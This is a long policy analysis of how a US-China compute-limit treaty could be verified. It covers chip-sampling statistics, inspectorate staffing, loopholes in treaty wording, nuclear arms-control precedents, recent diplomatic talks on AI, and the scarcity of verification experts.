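Small violations take many checks to find because nearly every chip the inspectors pick is in order. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection requires checking about 3N/d chips, where N is the total number of chips and d is the number missing, so a violation one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many checks. Raising the detection probability adds much less work. With 1,000 chips missing, going from 95% to 99% increases the number of checks from 299 to 460.

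If two people can open 30 servers a day, check the serial numbers and seals, and close them again, looking for 1,000 missing chips takes them ten days, or 20 person-days. Looking for 100 missing chips takes nearly 200 person-days. Checking all eight chips in an open server saves little if the operator has removed whole servers.

In the nuclear agreement, the aim is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities", and a compute agreement would need its own definition of a significant quantity. One option is the number of hidden chips that could finish a forbidden run before the next count. At half its rated speed, an H100 would perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations in three months, so about 257 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations between quarterly counts. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 257 of 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to examine about 1,160.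 With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, the significant quantity would be ten times larger and inspectors would have to examine only about 120 chips. With a lower limit, inspectors would have to check more chips even if the number of sites stayed the same.

Inspectors could accept a lower chance of detection on each visit. With 1,000 chips missing, 69 checks give a 50% chance of discovering that at least one is gone, and four such visits give a 94% chance over the year. But this works only if the chips stay missing all year, and by the last visit 1,000 H100s could have completed many forbidden runs.

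If the significant quantity, d, is a fixed number of chips, a square-root ceiling also becomes too low at large sites, because the sample grows in direct proportion to the site's size while the allowance grows only with its square root. At 100,000 chips, four counts a year take about 310 person-days, within the 380 that the illustrative rule allows. At a million chips, they take about 3,100, but the rule allows only 1,200. Sites that large are realistic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

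A careful cheat would also take a few chips from each of many sites, so N, the number of chips to sample from, becomes the country's whole stock. If that is five million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 each quarter to notice 257 missing. If each pair of inspectors checked 30 servers a day, this alone would take over 15,000 person-days a year, more than the IAEA spends in the field worldwide. This is a strong argument for seals, because an inspector can check a seal on a rack much faster than the servers behind it. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua.

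### Turning visits into staff

Counting is only part of a visit. The number of inspectors follows from how many visits they make and how long each one lasts:

*inspectors = sites × visits per year × days per visit × team size ÷ field days per inspector*

Inspecting 200 sites four times a year, with teams of six spending five days on each visit, would take 24,000 person-days a year. If each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, the agreement would need 240 inspectors. All five inputs are illustrative, though real figures exist for some of them. The table changes one input at a time. Its site counts come from Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates, which cover data centres of every kind.

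| Change to the illustrative case | Person-days a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24,000 | 240 |
| 51 field days per inspector, the IAEA's average | 24,000 | about 470 |
| 4.7 person-days per visit, the IAEA's average | about 3,700 | about 37 |
| Monthly visits | 72,000 | 720 |
| 335 sites, the low estimate above 10 megawatts | 40,200 | about 400 |
| 1,325 sites, the high estimate above 10 megawatts | 159,000 | 1,590 |
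| 10,000 sites, the low estimate above 0.1 megawatts | 1.2 million | 12,000 |

The assumption of 100 field days per inspector is probably too high. IAEA inspectors average about half that, and using their figure nearly doubles the staff needed. The assumption of 30 person-days per visit may also be too high, which would overstate the staff needed, as it is more than six times the nuclear average. But compute inspectors have more to do, because a team checking workloads has to work out what the chips were doing for the past three months, while a nuclear inspector can often measure material and check a seal. If the IAEA's averages applied to both assumptions, 73 inspectors would be enough for 200 sites, but two people probably couldn't check the workloads of a large data centre in two days.

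The number of sites affects the total number of inspectors most, because it varies far more than any other input. The narrowest proposals might include a few dozen sites. Belfield argues that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest AI companies, because few others can afford a frontier training run. If those companies had 30 large sites between them, 36 inspectors would cover them at the illustrative rates. An agreement covering every data centre above 0.1 megawatts would include 30,000 sites on Pilz and Heim's high estimate, a thousand times as many.

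Belfield also says that his scenarios would be much less attractive if developers learned to spread training across many places. Harack and colleagues plan for that possibility, as do Scher and Thiergart, who think states may have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. Both reports are concerned with determined states, whereas Belfield is mostly thinking about companies that follow domestic rules, so whether an agreement should cover a few dozen sites or thousands depends partly on whom it is meant to catch.

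The number of inspectors also depends on whether the threshold rises or falls. Belfield expects it to rise over time so that only a few frontier systems are ever above it, in which case the inspectorate could stay small. If states instead had to lower it to keep up with better algorithms, each reduction would bring smaller sites under the agreement, and these are more numerous.

Most small data centres would need much less than 120 person-days a year. Two people might rule one out in a day. Visiting all 10,000 once would take 20,000 person-days, or 200 inspectors with 100 field days each. Inspectors could also visit a random sample, using the same formula with sites in place of chips. If a hidden run used 30 of the 10,000 sites, 950 visits would give a 95% chance of reaching at least one. Repeating that every quarter would take 76 inspectors. But 257 chips would fit into three sites of about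 100 chips each. For the same chance of reaching one of the three, inspectors would need to make about 6,300 visits a quarter, which would take a staff of roughly 500. They would also have to recognise the violation once inside.

States could avoid much of this inspection work by moving their chips into fewer places. Scher and Thiergart list centralising and tracking existing chips among the steps that governments would have to start early. If a state moved the chips from a thousand small sites into ten large ones, inspectors would have far fewer sites to check, although the owners of the small sites would probably object.

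Visits may not work for sites that could break the limit quickly. The imagined data centre could finish its 56-hour forbidden run within the week's notice that the IAEA normally gives before a routine inspection at less sensitive facilities. One alternative is to station inspectors there permanently. Teams of 30, as at Votkinsk, at each of 30 sites would require 900 inspectors if nobody took leave. If each inspector works 220 days a year, keeping 30 present every day would require about 50 per site, or about 1,500 in total.

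A compute agreement might not need teams that large. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,760 of them. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all times would therefore require ten people per site, or 300 for 30 sites and 2,000 for 200. Cameras and sensors could replace some of them, but someone would have to analyse the recordings.

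### Analysts, laboratories and support staff

An inspectorate needs much more than field inspectors. In 2014 the IAEA spent €131 million from its regular budget on safeguards, plus nearly €32 million in other contributions, and its inspectors spent about 13,000 days in the field (IAEA 2015). That is over €12,000 per field day, but the money also pays for things such as equipment, laboratories and the people who process nearly a million accounting entries a year from member states.

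Work at headquarters also seems to be growing faster than work in the field. The agency analysed just over 400 satellite images in 2014 and acquired more than 2,800 in 2025, about seven times as many. The number of days spent in the field rose by less than a tenth between 2014 and 2023. An AI inspectorate would probably rely even more on analysis, because much of its evidence would be logs, network traffic and power readings.

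The 240-inspector case involves 800 visits a year. If each visit leaves 20 person-days of logs and repeated computations to analyze, the inspectorate would need roughly 73 analysts working 220 days each. Resolving instrument alarms would take another 41 analysts if each site had one alarm a day and each alarm took an hour. At ten alarms a day, it would take about 415, far more than the number of inspectors. Kimpson's power monitors would raise far more alarms than that if nobody combined them, so the design of the alarm system could affect staffing as much as the wording of the inspection clauses.

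The inspectorate would need other staff, including imagery and trade analysts, laboratory staff, technicians, interpreters, lawyers, planners and security officers. Allowing 160 for them brings the total to a little over 500, with slightly more than one support person per inspector. The allowance is a guess, and it excludes the national officials who would prepare declarations and escort inspectors.

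Only some of these people need rare skills. In a team of six, perhaps two must have trained large models or written the software that runs them across thousands of chips. The others count hardware, take measurements, conduct interviews and lead the team. The 240 inspectors would then include 80 engineers with this background. Most of the 73 log analysts would need it too, so even this modest inspectorate would need about 150 such engineers.

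## What expertise do negotiators need, and do the United States and China have it?

Negotiating teams would need far fewer engineers than the inspectorate, perhaps a dozen on each side, but would need them earlier. A mistake in the agreement's text would also do more harm than a mistake during an inspection, because inspectors can check only what the text allows.

### Deciding which operations count

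A FLOP threshold is a single number, but negotiators have to define what it adds up. For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total like this:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it trains on. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to run the model forwards, and about four per parameter to work backwards and calculate corrections to the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10²³ operations, just under a limit of 10²⁴.

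Developers who are short of memory often have the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If the chips recalculate everything, the six in the formula becomes an eight, and the same run takes 1.28 × 10²⁴ operations. Whether the run is legal then depends on whether the treaty counts every operation the chips perform or only those the training method requires. Inspectors could check a count of operations performed against their power readings, but they could calculate the required operations directly from a declaration. Some engineers also count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which would halve either total.

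Reinforcement learning makes the choice harder. Suppose a developer has the same model generate a trillion tokens of attempts at problems, then trains it on the best tenth of them. Generating the attempts takes about 2 × 10²³ operations, and the training takes only 6 × 10²². This would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models only if generating the attempts counted, so a clause must specify whether it does, not just mention "reinforcement learning".

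Negotiators also have to decide how to count training computation done in different places. Two companies could start from the same model, train separate copies with 6 × 10²³ operations each, and then average the parameters. The averaging takes almost no computing, but the combined model incorporates 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations of training. If the companies are in different countries, the treaty has to specify which government declares the combined model, and when.

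### How one phrase can open a loophole

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on "covered chips". A first draft of that promise might read:

> Each Party shall declare in advance any training run in which covered chips at a facility on its territory perform more than 10²⁴ operations.

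A lawyer might add "at a facility" to make clear who has to report, but that would let a developer split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations equally among three data centres. Each would perform 4 × 10²³ operations, which would take 10,000 H100s less than a day at half their rated speed. Inspectors could visit all three, verify every figure and find no violation.

Drafters could fix this by counting every operation that contributes to the same model, wherever the chips are. To stop developers from chaining runs together, as in the example of the forty experiments, they could also count the operations that produced the starting model. But that second rule would restrict developers nobody is worried about. A university that adapted DeepSeek-R1, for example, would inherit about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and exceed the limit before doing any training of its own. The MIRI draft avoids this by giving existing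 models a separate allowance for further training, but then someone has to make sure that developers can't use the allowance several times on the same model.

A diplomat can learn all of this, given time, but it is harder to notice that it matters when the other side proposes a small change of wording late in a negotiation. The people most likely to notice have trained models across several sites and know how they would get around the rule themselves. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want AI researchers to work with military leaders and arms control diplomats on agreements about military AI. A compute agreement would need the same mix of people.

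### Access and revision

To negotiate access, negotiators have to know what each record would reveal. In Daley's example, a joint technical secretariat receives narrowly specified reports of chip use, compares them with chip inventories, and asks to visit if something looks wrong. How much those reports reveal depends on their level of detail. A daily total of chip-hours shows how busy a site was. A power reading every few milliseconds could help reveal training, but a rival might also learn from it how efficiently the developer runs its jobs. Daley points out that better AI analysis increases this risk, because software that detects more violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. An engineer can estimate what a rival would learn at each level of detail, and a government then has to decide how much of that exposure to accept.

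Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its technical annexes without renegotiating the treaty, and in 2019 they added the novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. A compute agreement could put its threshold in a similar annex, or lower it automatically. If the agreement divided the threshold by three every year, the rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI drafters cite, the threshold would be 27 times lower after three years. If algorithms had improved fourfold each year instead, developers could train models that would once have needed 2.4 times the original threshold. If they had improved only twofold, the treaty would forbid models that would once have needed just 30% of the original threshold. Negotiators therefore need researchers who can say how uncertain the estimated rate is, and a rule for correcting it.

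The speed of the talks matters too. START, the 1991 US-Soviet nuclear treaty, took nine years to negotiate, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It. If training became three times as efficient each year, a compute limit set at the start of talks that long would allow the equivalent of nearly 20,000 times as much training by the end.

### What scientists settled in earlier talks

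In July 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether states could detect secret nuclear tests. James Fisk, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, led the Western team. The Soviet team, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fyodorov, also included a senior diplomat. The scientists left the question of whether to ban tests to their governments. After seven weeks, they agreed on a report that proposed a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships, with around 30 specialists at each station, or roughly 5,000 people in all. They expected the network to detect explosions as small as one to five kilotons. Above five kilotons, they thought the network would still be unable to identify 20 to 100 events a year as either earthquakes or explosions, and inspectors would have to visit those sites.

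The scientists had made political talks possible, and President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban the day after their conference ended. But they had based their seismic estimates largely on one small American underground test, Rainier, in 1957. The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958 and found that the signals were weaker than the scientists had assumed. In January 1959, American officials told the Soviets that the network would perform about as well for 20-kiloton explosions as the scientists had predicted for five-kiloton ones. Soviet officials suspected a political manoeuvre and did not want to reopen an agreed report. American scientists also calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Another group of experts met at the end of 1959 to discuss the new evidence but failed to agree.

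A compute agreement could easily run into the same problem. Most results on identifying training from power readings come from laboratory tests on one or two chips. Negotiators might base a whole inspection system on these results before anyone has tried the method in a large data centre. If the method then failed, the side that reported the failure would appear to be backing out of the agreement.

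By early 1963 the dispute had come down largely to how many inspections each side could make in a year. Daley recounts that Khrushchev offered three and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures, wording, and what an American negotiator had told a Soviet official. Khrushchev believed the negotiator had said two to four inspections would be enough, but Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten.

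Scientists could calculate how much the extra inspections would help. If 100 suspicious events occurred in a year and ten of them were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious events would do better. But scientists could not calculate for Kennedy whether a 27% chance was enough to deter a violation, or for Khrushchev how much spying he should accept to get a treaty. Daley calls both numbers political judgments. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

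The negotiations for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went much better, partly because the experts were also senior officials. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, joined the talks in February 2015. The Americans responded by bringing in Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist who was then Energy Secretary. Salehi had earned his doctorate in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Moniz had taught. Both could discuss centrifuge designs in detail and take proposals directly to the leaders of their governments.

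The Americans mainly wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, instead of the two or three months they estimated it needed then. That time depends on the number and type of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stockpile and how enriched it already is, so the negotiators could trade one against another. Scientists at the US national laboratories calculated the effect of each combination and checked plans to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it would produce much less plutonium. The final text limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges for ten years, and to a stockpile of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for fifteen. If the United States and China negotiated over compute, they would need laboratories like these that could calculate overnight how much the other side could train under a proposed change to the threshold.

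The scientists could also advise on access. Under the agreement, a dispute over visiting a suspicious site could last up to 24 days: 14 for Iran and the IAEA to reach a solution, seven for a commission of the parties to rule on it, and three for Iran to comply. Moniz defended the delay by arguing that traces of uranium are very hard to clean up. A delay that long would make the clause useless for compute, because the imagined data centre could finish its forbidden run ten times in 24 days and leave no physical residue.

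Moniz and Salehi could not settle how long the limits should last or which sanctions the United States should lift, and they could not make the agreement survive a change of president. Trump withdrew from it in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with its nuclear limits.

### The expertise-authority gap

Neither the United States nor China has an obvious counterpart to Moniz or Salehi for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an expertise-authority gap in both governments, where the people who understand frontier AI are not the ones with the power to decide. The table groups the main institutions the paper discusses by what they do.

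| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Security | National Security Agency, Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security, the army |
| Industry and chips | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), industry ministry |
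| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries, Vice Premier He Lifeng |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other US government body. But it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies and can't stop them from releasing a model. It is also politically weak. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. A separate group of specialists at the Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

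China's Foreign Ministry usually speaks for the country on AI, but Asia Society finds that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that run the industry. The ministry relies on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua University. The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although some of its members do. American officials would therefore find it hard to know whom to approach. According to Asia Society, they have not made much effort to find out, and even CAISI has had little serious contact with Chinese AI safety researchers.

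Asia Society focuses mainly on talks about testing and releasing models. A compute agreement would need people who know about chips and data centres, and the gap in that expertise may be narrower. The NDRC plans China's data-centre infrastructure, and one of its vice chairs, Huang Ru, is a leading microelectronics researcher. The US Commerce Department has spent years defining which chips companies may sell to China, so its staff have practice writing the kind of definitions a chip cap needs. But they have written those definitions to hold China back, and Beijing might not welcome them as neutral technical advisers.

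Officials who know about chips still have to learn how developers use them. According to Asia Society, small teams at the leading companies have that knowledge, and any agreement will need a way to involve them. This creates a conflict of interest, because the engineers who know where a threshold would hurt developers work for companies that would prefer it to hurt other companies.

### Who went to Geneva in 2024

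The two governments have held one formal meeting devoted to AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, and people disagree about how well the American side prepared for it. Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the United States sent "leading technical experts" to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. But Asia Society describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva, and says the channel did not survive the change of administration because it was staffed by general diplomatic and security personnel.

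The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) draws on accounts from four people who attended U.S.-China talks on AI. They described a large American delegation that arrived with high hopes, and a Chinese team that treated runaway AI as an academic concern and quickly turned to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, gives a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found his Chinese counterparts professional and courteous, but thought they were seeking an advantage.

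These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. National Security Council and State Department officials led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The Americans could have brought good technical advisers without bringing anyone who was responsible for testing frontier models or could commit the government to anything. Neither McGuire nor Asia Society names the advisers, so it is hard to judge how much they knew. McGuire and Center also have some reason to remember their own side as the serious one. All the participants' accounts come from Americans or unnamed sources, and a Chinese delegate might have said that export controls were the most important AI issue between the two countries.

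Everyone seems to agree that China sent few technical people, or none. It may have lacked suitable experts, or seen no reason to send them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". If he is right, more engineers on either side would have made little difference.

Six months later in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful but technically simple, with no quantities to define and no inspections.

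### The dialogue in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, American officials most wanted a joint working group of people with both technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. They hoped for at least one round of dedicated talks before Xi visited Washington in September.

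After several delays, AI became one item in trade negotiations between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Both men have plenty of authority, since Bessent has the President's confidence and He Lifeng has influence in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) through former colleagues. But Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the American agencies that want to take part, and the Treasury has little history of working on AI.

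Berkowitz reported that the dialogue the two governments agreed on in September was due to meet by November. Even the incident channel would need experts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. He expected this work to require dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

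Bessent had set out more technical plans for the November meeting in Shenzhen. In a speech quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accompanied Trump. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that their departments had just helped draft new restrictions on chip sales. China's summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but Washington had not yet published its own summary.

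In a television interview, Bessent announced the most specific result of the talks, an agreement between the leaders to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Bessent's wording also varied. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he speaks of "any military decisions" at one point and "major military actions" at another. Drafters of a written agreement would have had to choose between the two, because a missile-defence system that fires automatically at incoming rockets might break the broader promise but comply with the narrower one.

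Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government has proposed putting compute limits on the agenda. At the present pace, it would be a good result if the officials running the dialogue settled who answers the incident channel.

### What Track Two adds

Unofficial talks have gone further. Track Two talks are private meetings between experts from different countries, usually organised by think tanks or universities. The experts often brief their governments afterwards but can't commit them to anything, which makes it easier for the experts to say what they think. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who attended several meetings in Shanghai and Beijing last summer, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people can discuss sensitive subjects more candidly because they don't have to reach a public consensus.

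Governments can also use these meetings to try out ideas. Sarah Beran, a former White House official, told KPBS that after China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials floated proposals in Track Two about the level and subjects of new talks, then took them into formal negotiations. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits years of such discussions with making the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons possible. He took part in them, so he may overrate their influence, but the participants did have time to work on the subject. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features another participant, R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security.

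Track Two talks could be a good place to test definitions for a compute agreement. American and Chinese engineers could take a draft clause, try to design a training run that evades it, and show each other the results. A failure would not embarrass either government. Asia Society thinks China's AI safety researchers are the most likely source of the technical knowledge and trust that an official channel will need. Several of these researchers have already signed joint statements with Western scientists.

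Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who runs a dialogue on economics, says such meetings need some support from both governments and can't make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants find the Trump administration less interested than its predecessors. Experts who study AI safety may also be unusually worried about it, so agreement among them may be a poor guide to what the security services or the army would accept.

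### Is expertise what stands in the way?

McGuire, who also worked on arms control with Russia, thinks that China's interests are the main obstacle. He estimates that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI in 2026, and he thinks it believes it can catch up. In his view, China therefore has no reason to accept a limit that would freeze its position, and it has a strong incentive to use talks on AI safety to seek access to American technology. He wants the United States to tighten export controls until the gap is so wide that Beijing sees limits on both sides as a good deal. This could work, but China might instead put even more effort into its own chips and refuse to talk.

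Engineers can calculate the consequences of any limit on AI chips, but they can't find one that both the United States and China will think is fair. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China has about one-seventh of America's computing power. Suppose the United States has seven million AI chips and China has one million. If both accept a ceiling of two million, the United States has to give up five million, while China can double its stock. If both freeze their stocks, China has to accept a permanent disadvantage.

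Nuclear arms control is a rough test of whether expertise is enough, because Russia and the United States have plenty of experienced negotiators and inspectors. Yet New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. So decades of expertise aren't enough to produce an agreement when the politics are bad. The case doesn't show whether two governments that wanted an agreement could manage without the expertise.

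Some arms control negotiators are pessimistic about AI too. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the advisory firm Gladstone AI, interviewed leading negotiators and published their findings as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". In an interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because it would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and said that today's verification technology could not confirm that China had stopped. The Senate problem has little to do with expertise. A president can avoid it with a political agreement, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president can then leave just as easily. Verification is partly a matter of expertise, since engineers still have to invent much of the equipment. Harris expects the US and Chinese leaders to negotiate directly after a catastrophic AI incident, and wants the United States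 to have enforcement tools ready by then.

Others oppose limits on principle. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that any agreement would help Beijing, because China would cheat while American courts made American companies obey. They add that nobody can inspect or cap the things that matter, such as chip-hours, models and talent. They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this second argument. The argument is right about talent and mostly right about models, but too sweeping about chip-hours, which compute accounting could at least estimate at declared sites. The argument about cheating is more serious, because an agreement that only one side obeys is worse for that side than no agreement, and better drafting won't help if the other side has hidden chips that nobody can find.

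R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes binding limits, and offers two historical warnings. Japan left the naval limits of the 1920s and built without restriction while its rivals were still organised around them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. Both failures were real, but the convention had no inspectors, so its failure is better evidence against unverified promises than against verified limits. R Street also says that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. Compute is a flawed attempt to provide one. Despite opposing binding limits, R Street wants technical experts at the talks. It criticises China for sending diplomats instead of engineers to the earlier talks, and the Trump administration for putting the Treasury in charge of the new ones.

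The opposite view is that the two countries don't need to trust each other if both fear losing control of AI. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to worry, because an uncontrolled model could threaten its rule. It proposes a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations. In September, Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If Chinese officials say the same about the Americans, both governments could prefer a limit and still not get one. Verification is meant to solve this problem, and designing it takes experts.

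Expertise may also change what governments want. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* suggests that as more American hawks come to understand AI's risks as well as Jeremie Harris does, they will see that agreements with China make sense. Chinese views may be changing too. Center told WVIA that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that the leadership speaks about them a little more openly. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that people at Chinese institutes and companies raised AI safety without his asking, contrary to what former Biden officials had led him to expect. Chinese hosts may, however, tell foreign visitors what they think the visitors want to hear.

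This evidence suggests that a lack of political will currently limits agreements more than a lack of expertise does. Asia Society says that distrust and competition remain fundamental, but that the lack of capable institutions explains why even moments of political will may lead to nothing. Daley says that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

However, expertise takes longer to develop than political will, which can appear suddenly. McGuire argues that interests matter most, noting that Soviet and American negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis and then signed two agreements within nine months. But scientists had been working on test detection for more than four years before the crisis. They knew how to monitor explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space from a distance, and the two governments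 banned nuclear tests in all three environments in 1963. Scientists still couldn't reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both countries kept testing underground for almost thirty years.

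## How scarce are people with these skills?

The modest inspectorate described above would need about 150 engineers who have trained large models or run them across thousands of chips, and each negotiating team might need a dozen engineers. Nobody has counted the suitable people. As a rough guess, there are about a hundred specialists in AI verification, several hundred thousand people with transferable skills, and at most a few thousand arms control practitioners. Few people are in more than one of these groups.

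### Specialists in AI verification

Earlier in 2026, about 40 people met for two days in Berkeley, California, to plan the tools that a future AI agreement would need. They concluded that the field is tiny and held back by a lack of talent and money. The participants came from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits, and the workshop was initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They mostly agreed on a first system to build, which combines devices fitted outside the chips with a closely guarded cluster for repeating computations.

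The workshop's 40 participants are a poor basis for estimating the size of the field, because some presumably worked mostly on other things and some specialists must have been absent. If the workshop attracted between a quarter and a half of the people working seriously on the subject, the field had 80 to 160 members. People trying to recruit engineers also have a reason to emphasise how few there are, but the technical literature suggests they are right, since the same few names keep appearing on it. Scher and Kulp, for example, each co-wrote at least two of the studies discussed above.

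The field seems to have grown a little since then. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for repeating computations, with network taps and one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Both projects are useful but small. The imagined data centre with 10,000 chips would fill more than 300 racks, at four servers to a rack.

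The Berkeley participants thought that mainland China had a young but growing AI safety community and essentially nobody working on verification for a treaty. They were mostly judging from outside, and admitted they could not tell whether Chinese companies were unconcerned about AI risks or just careful about what they said in public. Chinese military or intelligence institutes might also have people working on verification without advertising it. If the participants were right, an agreement between the two countries would face a serious problem, because Chinese officials would not rely on American engineers to tell them that an American network tap was safe to install.

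### People with transferable skills

Most of the specialists on the workshop's wanted list work in existing professions. They include data-centre network engineers, cryptographers, hardware-security researchers, and engineers who work with FPGAs (chips that users can rewire for a particular task). The list also includes people who build hardware for high-frequency trading, because they know how to process network traffic very quickly.

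The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 180,000 information security analysts in 2023, a similar number of computer network architects, and about 80,000 computer hardware engineers. But far fewer of them could do this work. Most security analysts have never taken a chip apart, and someone who designs networks for a bank may never have seen the traffic from a training run.

Far fewer people have trained models at the largest scale. The contributor lists for GPT-4 and Gemini, with 287 and 1,254 names, give some idea of the number, but they include people who worked on data, safety and management. If ten companies worldwide each employ 300 people who know the software for large training runs well, the total is 3,000, and the inspectorate would have to attract one in twenty of them. The figure of 300 is a guess, and the true total could easily be twice or half as high.

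People can learn some of the necessary skills without working at one of these companies. Kimpson's experiments with power monitoring used a single H200 chip, as did Gargiulo and Kulp's, which a university can afford. Engineers can also learn to build and test network taps on small systems with ordinary components. It is harder to learn what normal activity looks like on 10,000 chips without operating a cluster of about that size.

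### Arms control practitioners

The IAEA's inspectors, who number about 275, and the OPCW's 100 are the easiest arms control practitioners to count. Others work in national inspection agencies, foreign ministries, weapons laboratories and universities, so the worldwide total could be a few thousand. Most of them know nothing about data centres, but interest in AI is growing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues produced their analysis of inspection treaties at a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 people, including graduate students and early-career researchers, worked with arms control data.

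US and Russian inspectors last visited each other's nuclear bases under New START in March 2020. The pandemic stopped the visits, and they had not resumed when the treaty expired. An American who became an arms inspector in 2021 has therefore never taken part in one. Those who have are older, and some have moved to other work or retired.

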